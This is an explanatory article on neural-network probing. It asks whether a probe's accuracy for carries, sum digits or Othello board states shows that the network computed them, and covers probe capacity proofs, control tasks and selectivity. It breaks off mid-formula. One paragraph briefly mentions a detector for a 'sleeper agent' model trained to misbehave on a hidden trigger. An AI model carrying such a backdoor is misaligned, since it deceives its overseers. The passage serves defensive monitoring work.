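# When a probe computes an algorithmic variable instead of reading it

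## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

Probing is a method for finding out what a neural network represents internally. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes, at some intermediate stage. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a chosen quantity from these activations. When the probe predicts the quantity well on inputs that were not in its training data, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the quantity. They have drawn such conclusions about parts of speech in sentences, object classes in photographs, and intermediate results in arithmetic and board games.

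Probe accuracy is harder to interpret for intermediate results, because they follow from the input by a fixed rule. If the activations still contain the input, a probe can apply the rule itself, and its accuracy then reflects its own calculation. High accuracy is a false positive when the probe derived the quantity this way and the network did not compute it. Whether this can happen depends first on how much of the input the activations retain.

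### Layers and the residual stream

Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are pieces of words in a language model, digits and signs in a network that does arithmetic, and moves in a network that plays a board game. The network first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear transformation at each position separately.

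Neither component overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\Big),$$

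where $h_0(x)$ is the embedding of the input $x$ and $h'_k$ is the stream between the two components of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The embedding is a term of this sum at every depth. A later layer can cancel it by adding the opposite vector, but nothing in the architecture requires that. Attention brings in information about the earlier tokens in the same additive way. After a layer or two, the vector at the last position of "47 + 38 =" may therefore contain all four digits, whether or not the network has done anything with them. The identities and positions of the tokens, in whatever form a layer still carries them, are the raw input features.

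In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer of this kind almost surely gives two different prompts two different final vectors at the last position. They treat the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights separates the prompts. Training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the measure-zero set. They also ran billions of tests on six language models and found no two prompts that shared a vector. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between vectors grew with depth. Finally, they gave an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations of one layer by trying candidate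 tokens one position at a time.

The theorem has exceptions, since quantised weights and non-smooth activation functions can cause different inputs to produce the same vector. It also guarantees only that the vectors differ, and the difference can be too small for a simple probe to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, makes the related point that the activations determine the input, but computing the input from them remains hard. Still, one cannot assume that a deep layer has discarded the digits.

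### Linear and MLP probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name for image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network. A linear probe on the activation vector $h$ has the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are weights that the probe learns and softmax turns the resulting scores, one per class, into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. An MLP probe puts at least one layer of nonlinear units in between. With one such layer, the form is

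$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big), \qquad g(u) = \max(0, u).$$

The hidden units let the probe combine features, for instance by responding only when two of them occur together. They also make it much larger. If the activations have 512 dimensions and there are three classes, a linear probe has 1,536 weights and an MLP probe with 100 hidden units has 51,500, not counting biases.

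Training a probe requires a set of inputs for which the researcher knows the right value of the quantity. For arithmetic or a board game, a short program can compute these labels. The researcher runs the network on each input, stores the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, fits the probe to most of the pairs of vector and label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained, so the measurement cannot alter the network. Fitting a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

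A probe's accuracy needs to be compared at least with that of the majority guess, which always gives the most common label. Suppose a probe predicts whether adding two random digits produces a carry. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more. Always answering "no carry" is therefore right 55% of the time, and a probe with 60% accuracy is only five percentage points better.

Probing in language processing dates to 2015. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) names Köhn and Gupta et al. as perhaps the first to use it, for classifiers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Work in 2016 examined how much syntax translation networks had learned, and what kind. Researchers disagreed about what a good score meant. Belinkov found that they spoke of a representation's quality, its readability, or the extractability of information from it, often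 without defining these terms. Some took a good score as evidence of how the network performed its task. His main objection is that the network and the probe are trained separately. The probe's score depends on the labels the researcher chose, and it does not establish that the network uses the property to produce its output.

The older reading is still common. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits a linear probe at every layer to separate clean from corrupted representations, and describes this test as the standard way to give meaning to the claim that a model has encoded a feature. *Excess Separability* (2026), from the same month, takes the stricter view that accuracy is uninformative without a baseline. Barez and colleagues largely agree. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses, comparing layers and auditing a model for sensitive information, but advise against using them alone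 to support claims about mechanism.

### Algorithmic variables

An algorithmic variable is an intermediate quantity that a step-by-step procedure for the task would compute. To add 47 and 38 by the school method, one first adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, then writes 5 and carries 1. The tens then give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. The carry is an algorithmic variable because the method computes it from the units digits and uses it to find the tens digit of the answer.

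A richer case is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, and then probed it for the state of the board. The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start.

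D5 is one of those four squares (letters mark the rows and numbers the columns). D5 and E4 start white, and D4 and E5 start black. Black opens at C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, the diagonal from C6 to E4 traps D5 and turns it white again. If White replies at C4, D4 flips instead and D5 stays black. The two games differ in a single token, and no token in the vocabulary names D5. Its colour is an algorithmic variable that one can find only by playing out the moves.

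Li and colleagues observe that the state of a square (empty, black or white) is in general a nonlinear function of the tokens, although a program to compute it is easy to write. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, since it depends only on whether the square's token has occurred. Always guessing "empty", the most common state over all squares and positions, is right about 53% of the time.

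Researchers look for such variables because very different internal processes can produce correct answers. There are only 10,000 additions of two two-digit numbers, counting from 00 to 99, so a network could store every answer. With eight-digit numbers there are $10^{16}$, so stored answers cannot explain good performance, but shortcuts that work on most inputs might. Finding a carry in the activations would suggest that the network works through steps. Li and colleagues similarly wanted to know whether a network trained on sequences memorises surface statistics or represents the process that generates the sequences.

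Intermediate values can also distinguish two procedures that always give the same answer. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks on nested sums such as (10 − (5 + 3)), read one symbol at a time. One procedure solves the inner bracket first. After reading the 3, it has a subtotal of 8, with the 10 set aside. Another keeps a running total and subtracts each number as it arrives, so at the same point it has 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. The results of probing for each set of values depend on which procedure the network follows, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded that their recurrent networks used something close to the running total.

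A network can compute a variable that a probe reads without having learned a general algorithm. For example, it might have learned the carry for each of the hundred digit pairs and apply this in the units column, but still fail on 999 + 1, where each carry after the first depends on the one before. The variable may also play no part in the answer, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. Showing that a network has learned to add requires evidence about the remaining steps and about numbers unlike those in its training data.

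### Three sources of a probe's success

All of this presupposes that the network computed the variable, and probe accuracy does not guarantee that. Let $z = v(x)$ be the variable, where $v$ is the rule that produces it from the input (add the units and compare with ten, or play out the moves). Let $h = e(x)$ be the activations at some layer. If different inputs always give different activations, then $h$ determines $x$, and

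$$z = v\big(e^{-1}(h)\big).$$

A perfect predictor of $z$ from $h$ therefore exists at every layer that retains the input, including layers where the network has not begun to compute $z$. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that the encoding is lossless for a large class of transformers. In a given experiment, the open question is whether the probe was expressive enough, and had enough data, to learn the rule $v$.

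Measuring how much information a layer contains about the carry is not enough to tell whether the network has computed it. With random digits, the carry has an entropy of about 0.993 bits. The digits determine the carry, so they contain all of this information, and further processing cannot add to it, by the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio cite. A layer that retains both digits therefore contains the same 0.993 bits before and after the network computes the carry. The computation can only change how easily a simple probe can extract the carry. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block, although the later layers cannot have held more information about the image than the earlier ones.

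A probe can therefore succeed at predicting the carry in 47 + 38 in three cases. The network may have computed the carry and added it to the residual stream, where the probe reads it. The layer may contain only the digits, so that the probe itself adds 7 and 8 and checks whether the sum is at least ten. Or the network may have done part of the computation, for example by forming the sum 15, which the probe then compares with ten. The probe's accuracy can be the same in all three cases.

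In 2023, Neel Nanda gave an early warning about probing networks trained on tasks of this kind. He wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that one must keep track of whether a probe is "just reading out the feature, or actually computing the feature itself" from simpler features. In his extreme case, the probe is a much more powerful model that extracts the list of moves and computes the board from scratch.

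Nanda also suspected that the MLP probe used by Li and colleagues computed part of its answer itself. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and on his account it represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, with no direct code for black and white. To answer "white", a probe must then combine that fact with whose turn it is. The disc is white if White is to move and owns it, or if Black is to move and does not own it. This is an exclusive-or, which one layer of hidden units can compute but a weighted sum of the two facts cannot. Nanda offered this explanation as speculation. If it is right, the network did nearly all of the computation and the probe very little, whereas a probe given only the moves would have to do all of it. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish a property *encoded in* a representation from one merely *computable from* it.

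For some uses, it hardly matters whether a probe reads a variable or computes it. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, which is all a safety monitor needs. But to claim that a network adds by carrying, we need to know whether the network or the probe computed the carry.

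Researchers use four main checks to guard against false positives. A control task keeps the inputs but assigns labels at random to input types. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which accounts for how well the probe can memorise labels. An input-only baseline trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on its embedding, to measure how accurate it is without the later layers. An altered-rule control tests whether a probe can predict the result of a different rule on the same inputs, when the network's training gave it no reason to compute that result. In a comparison across layers, researchers look for the depth at which accuracy rises, on the assumption that a variable should become easier to read once the network has computed it.

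## How a probe can work out a carry or a sum digit from the digits alone

Suppose a layer contains only two digits, so a probe for the carry has to do the addition itself. In this simple case, we can calculate exactly how well each kind of probe can perform.

Let the digits be $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 9, and let the layer hold them in one-hot code. A one-hot code is a vector with a 1 in the place of the value that occurs and 0 everywhere else, so the digit 7 becomes ten numbers with a 1 in the eighth place (the first place stands for 0). The layer then consists of 20 numbers, of which exactly two are 1. In a linear probe, only the two weights that meet a 1 contribute, so the score for a class $k$ is

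$$S_k(a,b) = u_k(a) + v_k(b),$$

where $u_k(a)$ is the weight for the value $a$ of the first digit and $v_k(b)$ the weight for the value $b$ of the second. (The probe's constant term can go into either.) The ten weights for a digit can be any ten numbers. As Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, points out, this makes any function of a digit linear in its one-hot code. The restriction is that the contribution of one digit cannot depend on the other.

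### Carries

The carry is 1 when $a + b \ge 10$. A linear probe can compute it by using each digit's value as its weight, giving the class "carry" the score $a + b - 9.5$ and the class "no carry" the score 0. The carry score is 5.5 for 7 and 8, so the probe predicts "carry", and −0.5 for 4 and 5, so it predicts "no carry". Because the sum is always a whole number, the score is never zero, and its sign is right for all 100 pairs of digits. Always guessing "no carry" is right for 55. The borrow in $a - b$ works the same way, with the score $b - a - 0.5$.

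The probe can even identify the sum $s = a + b$, which has 19 possible values. It can give each value $k$ from 0 to 18 the score $ks - k^2/2$. This equals $s^2/2 - (s-k)^2/2$, so it is highest when $k = s$.

Carries in longer numbers look harder, because each may depend on the one before. A probe does not need to follow that chain. If the digits of two three-digit numbers are $a_3a_2a_1$ and $b_3b_2b_1$, the top place produces a carry exactly when the total reaches 1,000:

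$$100(a_3+b_3) + 10(a_2+b_2) + (a_1+b_1) \ge 1000.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of one-hot codes, which the probe compares with 999.5. In 457 + 543, the hundreds digits and the tens digits each add to 9, so the top carry depends on a carry from the units. The weighted sum is 900 + 90 + 10 = 1,000, so the probe outputs "carry". For 456 + 543 the sum is 999, and the probe outputs "no carry". The same method works for numbers of any length.

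The weights do not have to be exact for the probe to score high. Suppose the probe uses only the hundreds digits. These determine whether there is a carry unless they add up to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. Answering "no carry" in those cases is right 50.5% of the time, so the probe is right 95.05% of the time overall. If it also uses the tens digits, the carry is undetermined only in the 1% of cases where both columns add up to 9, and its accuracy is 99.55%.

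Researchers often choose a linear probe because it is too simple to do much computation of its own. But it can still compute a carry from the digits, since that takes only one weighted sum and one threshold. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports that linear probes for the carries in three-digit additions reach close to 100% accuracy by layer 19 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, against a random baseline of 50%. Probes given only the digits, in a suitable form, could be just as accurate.

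### The units digit of a sum

The variable could also be the units digit of the sum, $d = (a + b) \bmod 10$, which is 5 for 7 + 8. No linear probe on one-hot digits predicts it correctly for every pair, even though it contains less information than the sum, which a linear probe can predict without error.

Suppose one did. For every pair, the score of the right label $d$ would then be higher than the score of the label one step up, $d + 1$ (with 0 following 9). Add up the scores of the right labels over all 100 pairs. If we hold $a$ fixed and let $b$ run from 0 to 9, $d$ takes each value from 0 to 9 once. The weights for that $a$ therefore contribute $u_0(a) + u_1(a) + \dots + u_9(a)$. The same holds for each $b$, so

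$$\sum_{a,b} S_d(a,b) = \sum_a \sum_k u_k(a) + \sum_b \sum_k v_k(b).$$

Adding up the right labels' scores over all pairs uses every weight exactly once. As $b$ runs from 0 to 9, $d + 1$ also takes each value once, so the scores of the labels $d + 1$ add up to the same total. If the right label scored higher than $d + 1$ on every pair, its total would be larger, so it cannot score higher on every pair.

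A similar argument shows how many errors the probe must make. Take the four pairs 0 + 0, 5 + 5, 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, whose units digits are 0, 0, 5 and 5. Let $D = S_0 - S_5$ be the lead of label 0 over label 5. To get all four right, the probe needs $D$ to be positive for the first two and negative for the last two. But $D$ is also a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, so

$$D(0,0) + D(5,5) = D(0,5) + D(5,0).$$

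A positive number would have to equal a negative one, so the probe gets at least one of the four wrong. The same reasoning applies to $(a, b)$, $(a+5, b+5)$, $(a, b+5)$ and $(a+5, b)$ for any $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 4. These 25 groups cover all 100 pairs without overlap, so the probe makes at least 25 errors and its accuracy is at most 75%. The same groups give the same limit for predicting whether the sum is odd.

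A linear probe can reach the limit by giving one label to each sum from 4 to 13: labels 4 to 9 for the sums 4 to 9, and labels 0 to 3 for the sums 10 to 13. If $m_k$ is the sum that belongs to label $k$, the scores $m_k s - m_k^2/2$ pick the label whose sum is nearest to $s$. The sums from 4 to 13 arise from

$$5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 75$$

pairs, and the probe gets all of these right. It gives the label 4 to sums below 4 (10 pairs) and the label 3 to sums above 13 (15 pairs), which is always wrong. Its accuracy is 75%, where chance is 10%.

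Training does not necessarily find such weights. Shalev Merin fitted a linear probe to the one-hot codes of the operands' units digits, using additions that covered all 100 pairs, and it predicted the units digit of the sum with an accuracy of 0.10. This follows from the totals above. Whatever the weights are, the right label's lead over the label any fixed number of steps up averages zero over all pairs, so a lead on some pairs always comes with an equal deficit on others. A deficit raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, more than a lead of the same size lowers it. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives every label a probability of 10%, and training ends up there because the problem is convex. For carries, a linear probe can separate the two classes completely, and training moves towards weights that do so.

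A linear probe that predicts the sum's units digit with 95% accuracy is therefore better evidence than one that predicts a carry equally well, because the score would be impossible if the layer held the two digits only as separate codes. The network must have combined the digits, but not necessarily by adding them. Shalev Merin probed the language model Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote the result of a single-digit operation. At that point, linear probes predicted four random functions of the two operands with an accuracy of 0.99–1.00, as accurately as they predicted the sum and the difference. Once a layer has mixed the digits this thoroughly, the 75% limit no longer applies.

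### Three hidden units

An MLP probe with three hidden units gets the units digit right for every pair, even from separate one-hot codes. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ and let the hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 9), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 10).$$

The first unit is simply $s$, because the sum is never negative. The difference $h_2 - h_3$ is 0 when $s$ is at most 9, and $(s - 9) - (s - 10) = 1$ when $s$ is at least 10, so it is the carry. The quantity

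$$t = h_1 - 10(h_2 - h_3)$$

is then the sum without its tens, which is the units digit. The output layer gives digit $k$ the score $kt - k^2/2$, which is highest for $k = t$. These scores are weighted sums of the hidden units plus a constant, as the form of the probe requires.

For 7 + 8, the hidden units are 15, 6 and 5, so $t = 15 - 10 = 5$. The digits 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, and the other digits score lower.

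This probe has 90 weights, 60 into the hidden units and 30 out of them, while a linear probe for the same ten labels has 200. The smaller probe succeeds because it can add the digits and then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what a probe can compute.

With two more hidden units, a probe can compute the tens digit of the sum of two two-digit numbers. One unit holds $a_2 + b_2$, and a pair computes the carry from the units column, as above. Another pair computes the carry out of the tens column by comparing $10(a_2+b_2) + (a_1+b_1)$ with 100. The tens digit is $a_2 + b_2$ plus the first carry minus ten times the second. For 57 + 68 = 125, this gives 5 + 6 + 1 − 10 = 2. Five hidden units also suffice for any digit in the sum of much longer numbers, because each carry is a single threshold. Here too, a linear probe can be right at most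 75% of the time.

### From one-hot codes to real layers

No real layer sets aside 20 numbers for two digits, but it does not have to. Suppose that the one-hot codes $x$ can be recovered from the activations $h$ by some linear map, $x = Rh + r$. A linear probe on the digits then becomes

$$Wx + c = (WR)h + (Wr + c),$$

which is a linear probe on the layer. The map merges into the probe's weights, and training finds the product $WR$ directly without first finding $R$. In an MLP probe, the map merges into the first layer of weights in the same way. Everything above therefore applies to any layer from which a linear map recovers the digits.

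A probe needs less than this to compute the carry. It only has to recover $a + b$ to within 0.5, so the digits' values are enough.

Even when a linear probe can name each digit correctly, a linear probe for the carry may still fail. Suppose a layer stores each digit $d$ as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi d/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/10)$. A linear probe can name the digit by choosing the direction closest to the point, but no linear probe can get all the carries right from two such circles.

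Let $f(a)$ be what the first digit contributes to the carry score. The pair $(a-1,\, 10-a)$ adds up to 9 and has no carry, while $(a,\, 10-a)$ adds up to 10 and has one. The second digit is the same in both, so $f(a)$ must be greater than $f(a-1)$ for every $a$ from 1 to 9. On a circle, any weighted sum of the coordinates takes opposite values at opposite points, so $f(0) + f(5) = f(4) + f(9)$, even after adding a constant. But if $f$ rose at every step, the right side would be larger, so $f$ can't meet both conditions.

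The full one-hot code needs nine numbers per digit besides a constant. The circle supplies two. Three more circles, which the digits go round two, three and four times, supply another six. The ninth number takes one value for even digits and another for odd digits. How closely language models meet the condition has to be measured.

### How language models store digits

The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), which gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit place. Each probe maps the activations linearly to a plane and converts the angle of the resulting point into a digit. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, they got every digit of a test number right 91% of the time in Llama and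 92% in Mistral. In most other number bases, accuracy stayed below 20%.

Mistral has one token per digit, but Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The token for 375 contains no separate 3, 7 and 5 that the network could copy, so the network must have learned the digit code. Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses this code. They gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and edited the activations to shift one digit by five. Shifting the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The answer changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. The circular digit code therefore affects the answer, but Levy and Geva leave open the possibility that the network has other codes for the same number.

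Number embeddings show signs of more than one circle. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings of number tokens in eight models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). In language models, these embeddings contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Linear probes predicted the units digit of numbers that were not in the training data with a Cohen's kappa of at least 99.4, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For ten equally common digits, this is an accuracy of about 99.5%. The probes used the embeddings before any layer had processed them.

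A repeating pattern in a model's number embeddings does not guarantee that a probe can read the digit. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, whose embeddings had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers than those of a comparable transformer, yet linear probes on them did no better than chance. Numbers with the same units digit varied so much that they obscured the pattern. The pretrained models did not have this problem, and digits remained readable in deeper layers. Linear probes on the middle layers of seven models read the units digit of numbers up to 999,999 with a kappa of at least 98.1.

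Number codes are also present when models process ordinary text. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) introduced a sinusoidal probe that retrieves whole numbers from embeddings with very high accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied such probes to every layer of six models processing sentences about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and the weak results were mostly in the first and last layers. The probes' scores are weighted sums of the activations, so these are linear probes whose weights must follow sine waves.

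The form of a probe's output can greatly affect its accuracy. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared several probes on three-digit problems, including one that outputs an angle. The linear probes did poorly, but the others recovered the model's answer with high accuracy from deeper layers. A linear probe would be expected to do poorly when the digits lie on a circle, because it must output a digit's value as a single weighted sum.

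Most of this work probes for a number at its own tokens, but a probe for the carry needs both operands at the same position. Shalev Merin tested this in Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers up to four times, with bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?". At the last token of the question, a linear probe read the units digits of both numbers at 0.96–1.00. In word problems with varied wording, the same kind of probe read a digit from the question at only 0.15–0.23. The digit was still there, but the varied wording made it hard to pick out from a single prompt. When Shalev Merin compared copies of a question that differed only in that digit, a probe read it at 0.92–0.97.

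Uniform prompts therefore make it much easier for a probe to do the arithmetic itself, and studies of addition typically use them. Yan's prompts, for instance, all have the form "Calculate: num1+num2 = ".

### Memorising pairs and learning the rule

A probe can predict a carry or a sum digit from the digits alone, either by storing the answer for each pair of digits or by learning the rule.

An MLP probe with 100 hidden units can store any table of answers for the 100 pairs of digits. Each pair of values $(i, j)$ gets its own unit, which adds the one-hot entries for $a = i$ and $b = j$, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. The result is 1 when both values occur and 0 otherwise. The unit's output weights can then hold any label for the pair, even a random one, which is why control tasks with random labels can detect such a probe. Holding out pairs also reveals memorising. If we leave 7 + 8 out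 of the training data, its unit is never active during training, so the unit's output weights get no training signal and the probe does no better than chance on 7 + 8 in the test.

A perfect score on held-out pairs is not evidence that the network added the digits, because a linear probe can learn the carry rule from very little training data. The ten pairs that add up to 9 and the nine that add up to 10 are enough. As shown above, a linear probe that gets these right must have a contribution $f(a)$ that rises at every step, and the same argument applies to the contribution $g(b)$ of the second digit. Any other pair with a carry, such as 7 + 8, scores higher than the pair with the same first digit that adds up to 10, in this case 7 + 3, which is already on the carry side. Any other pair without a carry, such as 2 + 4, scores lower than the pair with the same first digit that adds up to 9,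 in this case 2 + 7, which is on the other side. Every linear probe that fits these 19 pairs therefore gets the remaining 81 right without having seen them.

A linear probe for the units digit of a sum can do worse than chance on a held-out pair. If only 7 + 8 is missing from the training data, the remaining pairs with a first digit of 7 have every label except 5, and so do those with a second digit of 8. The fit therefore lowers the score of 5 for both digits, although 5 is the right answer for 7 + 8. An MLP probe may either memorise the training pairs or learn the rule for addition, since it has the capacity for both. The same is true of full-size networks. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers whose sum was at most 999, with one token per number. Two networks started from the same random weights but were trained with different optimisers. Both reached 100% accuracy on the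 training problems, but only one went on to solve new ones.

A random split of the problems can leave every pair of units digits in the training set. In 5,000 random three-digit additions, each pair occurs about 50 times. A probe that has memorized the carry for each of the 100 pairs will then predict the first carry perfectly, even on problems it has never seen. Ruling this out requires keeping some units pairs out of the training set.

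Leaving out a whole digit is a more demanding test. If the first number never ends in 7 during training, the weight for that 7 stays where it started, usually near zero. When the weights for the other digits are centred on zero, the probe treats 7 like an average digit and misses the carry in 7 + 3 and 7 + 4. A probe that reads a carry the network has computed would avoid this problem, but so would a probe on a layer that also stores the size of the digits along one direction, because the weights learned from the other digits would extend to 7. Shalev Merin found a partial direction of this kind in Ouro-1.4B, with an $R^2$ of 0.57, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations.

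The table gives the accuracies that follow from the arithmetic when the layer holds only one-hot digits and all digits are equally likely.

| Variable | Most common label | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in $a + b$ | 55% | 100% | 100% with 1 hidden unit |
| Borrow in $a - b$ | 55% | 100% | 100% with 1 hidden unit |
| The sum $a + b$ (0 to 18) | 10% | 100% | 100% with 1 hidden unit |
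| Carry out of the top place, three-digit numbers | 50% | 100% | 100% with 1 hidden unit |
| Whether $a + b$ is odd | 50% | 75% at best, 50% after ordinary training on all pairs | 100% with 2 hidden units |
| Units digit of $a + b$ | 10% | 75% at best, 10% after ordinary training on all pairs | 100% with 3 hidden units |
| Tens digit of the sum, two-digit numbers | 10% | 75% at best, 10% after ordinary training on all pairs | 100% with 5 hidden units |

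## Control tasks, selectivity and the size of the probe

A probe with enough weights can store the right answers for its training inputs. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can store. They trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which no network could have computed in advance, and checked how many it got right. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. This check works well for parts of speech, which they designed it for, but for a carry, selectivity can be high even when the probe has done all of the addition itself.

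### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang trained a probe to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the word's activation vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these tags to every word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely to be drawn, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. If "river" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, the right answer for "river" was always "past-tense verb". They then trained a second probe of the same form to predict these random tags from the same activations.

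A probe can learn control-task labels only by recognising each word and storing its tag. It has to guess the tag of any word missing from its training data. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance on the rest.

Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an informal account of the method, compares the problem to photography. We can train an image classifier on a camera's pictures, but we would not conclude that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

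The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical annotation. The results below are for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in per cent and percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
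| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was barely better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it learned far more of the random tags. Much of its 97.3% accuracy could therefore have come from recognising words and remembering their usual tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help the MLP, although it was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did help, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

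The number of weights does not explain these differences. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has 46,080 weights, not counting constants. The MLP with 10 hidden units has 10,690, yet it learned more of the random tags.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the real task is. Hewitt and Liang tested a second task, in which the probe predicts which word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has one fixed target: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The large MLP probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two similar properties in more recent models, and explains that a word's identity is easier to read from the residual stream than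 its place in the sentence structure. The same study followed probes during a network's training and found that control scores changed very little, so for many tasks the selectivity curve had almost the same shape as the curve of the real scores, at a different height.

Control tasks still catch mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used MLP probes on a task about the colours of objects in six language models, and checked whether the right answer was among a probe's ten highest-scoring ones. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which labels were in use. The probes scored at least 0.82 on all six models, but control probes matched or beat them, so the study would have reported six false positives without the control task. For the base Llama model, the scores were 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control.

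### Selectivity for a carry

Suppose a layer holds only the digits of two numbers from 000 to 999 in one-hot code, which takes 60 values. The variable is the carry out of the hundreds column, which is 1 when the two numbers add up to at least 1,000. The carry is 1 for 499,500 of the million possible pairs, so guessing is right about half the time. A linear probe gets every pair right with one weighted sum, as shown above. The network has only copied the digits, so the probe has done the whole addition. A check against false positives should give a warning here.

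To build a control task, we have to decide what receives a random label. The choice is obvious for parts of speech, because each label belongs to a word. Belinkov noted that it is much less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. The carry presents the same difficulty because it is a property of the whole problem. We could give random labels to the values of a single digit, to pairs of digits, or to pairs of whole numbers.

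A control task can use a single digit by randomly assigning "carry" or "no carry" to each of the ten values of the first number's hundreds digit. A linear probe can give a weight of 1 to the values labeled "carry" and −1 to the others. Its control accuracy is then 100% and its selectivity is 0.

Now toss a coin for each of the million pairs of numbers instead. The ten entries for a digit always add up to 1, so one weight per digit is redundant. The probe has 6 × 9 + 1 = 55 free weights, including its constant. By a standard counting theorem, a linear probe with 55 free weights can divide $N$ points into two classes in at most

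$$2\sum_{i=0}^{54}\binom{N-1}{i} \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{eN}{54}\right)^{54} \approx 2^{844}$$

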